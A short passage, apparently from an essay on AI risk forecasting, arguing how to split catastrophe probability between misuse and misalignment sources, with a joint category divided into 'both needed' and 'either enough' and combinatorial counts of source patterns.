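**A joint category** is best for forecasting because every catastrophe appears exactly once and the figures add up to 6 points. But it can become a catch-all for cases nobody wants to think about. In the example it would be the largest category, with 4 of the 6 points, yet a misuse team and a misalignment team might each assume the other was responsible for it. The "other" label in the AI Risk Repository is already a catch-all, because it doesn't separate interactions from unclear descriptions.

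Dividing the joint category into "both needed" and "either enough" solves most of this, because a planner can then see whether fixing one source would be enough. From the resulting four numbers, anyone can work out the causes, the effect of removing a source, the Shapley shares and the assignment by intent. If they know the costs, they can also work out the assignment by cheapest prevention. Someone who knows only that misalignment is "17% of the risk" can't work out any of the rest.

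The number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of sources. If no source ever prevents harm, two sources have four patterns, three have 18, and four, such as Shah and colleagues' areas, have 166. Nobody could estimate all of them. A forecaster would have to estimate the few combinations that carry most of the risk and group the rest into a single labeled remainder, as engineers do with large fault trees.
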